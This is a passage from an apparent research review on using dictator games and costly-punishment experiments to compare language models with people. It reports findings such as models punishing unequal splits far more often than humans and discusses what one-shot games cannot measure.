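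A dictator can respond to the recipient's plan instead of a past move. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, ran tournaments in which every player wrote its strategy in ordinary language, and the dictator could read the recipient's strategy before deciding whether to share. A language model worked out what the dictator's strategy implied in each case. Strategies that shared with cooperators and took from exploiters did best. Always sharing and always taking were both weakly dominated, meaning that for each, some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The result shows which strategies succeed, but not what models would choose if left to themselves. It also shows that a dictator game can include conditional cooperation with very little added to it.

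### Punishing at any price

Costly punishment is a one-shot response that has been compared in models and people on a large scale. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) told participants that someone had divided 30 points with a receiver, in splits ranging from 15/15 to 20/10 in the divider's favour. Each participant had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The main comparison covered 1,017 people and 4,068 simulated participants run on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

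People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more often than people overall. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. The models' punishment rate jumped between 15/15 and 16/14, then hardly changed as the split became more unequal. The models also responded less to the cost of punishing than people did, though the two reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, came closer to people. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more, probably because it didn't understand the task.

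The models leaned towards punishing even when the split was 16/14 and the price was high. This is hard to explain with a fixed preference about payoffs. A participant who pays 9 points to take 16 away from the divider must put a weight below −0.56 on the divider's payoff. Inequality aversion doesn't help explain it either. Before punishing, the participant has 10 points, 6 fewer than the divider and 4 fewer than the receiver. Afterwards it has 1 point, which is 1 more than the divider and 13 fewer than the receiver.

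A reaction to the other person's conduct is a better explanation, but the reaction is unusual. In people, r seems to become more negative as the other person's behaviour gets worse, while in these models it changes by roughly the same amount after any departure from an even split, whatever its size. This looks more like enforcing a rule than disliking someone in proportion to what they did. It also fits the view that many models treat half as the correct answer when they divide money themselves. The weak response to price may have a simpler cause, since it isn't clear that 9 points are worth anything to a model.

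The gap between the models and people depends partly on the procedure. In the main comparison, both had to rate their feelings before deciding. In a second study without those ratings, both punished less. The ratings affected GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 more than they affected people, so the main comparison exaggerates how punitive these three models are. The four models are also old by now, and newer ones may weigh the price of punishing more sensibly.

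An ordinary dictator game would not measure an agent's readiness to punish. An agent that splits evenly would get the same score as one that splits evenly and also punishes everyone who doesn't, though the two would be very different to deal with.

### What still needs a repeated game

A task that asks for a single response to a known move deliberately leaves out expectations. In many real interactions, both sides must act without knowing what the other will do, and a model that responds well to known moves may still start by defecting because it predicts that the other side will defect. Asking the model to predict the other side's move as well as choose its own would help, as long as the researcher scores the two separately.

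A dictator game can partly test the effects of reputation. The prompt can say that the recipient has a record of cheating, and the model's gift can then depend on that record. The reasoning models that de Melo and colleagues tested did respond to this kind of information, cooperating 62% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42% with partners described as competitive. But a one-shot choice with no audience can't show whether a model would treat people better if others would hear about it.

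A single game also cannot show how a relationship recovers from a mistake, or how much a model will invest in a relationship it expects to last. Gemini 3 Pro would probably defect as the second mover in a single game, since it did so in the last round of Affonso's games. That result would correctly measure what the model does when it has nothing left to gain, but it would be a poor guide to the model's behavior in the first nine rounds, when it cooperated more than half the time.
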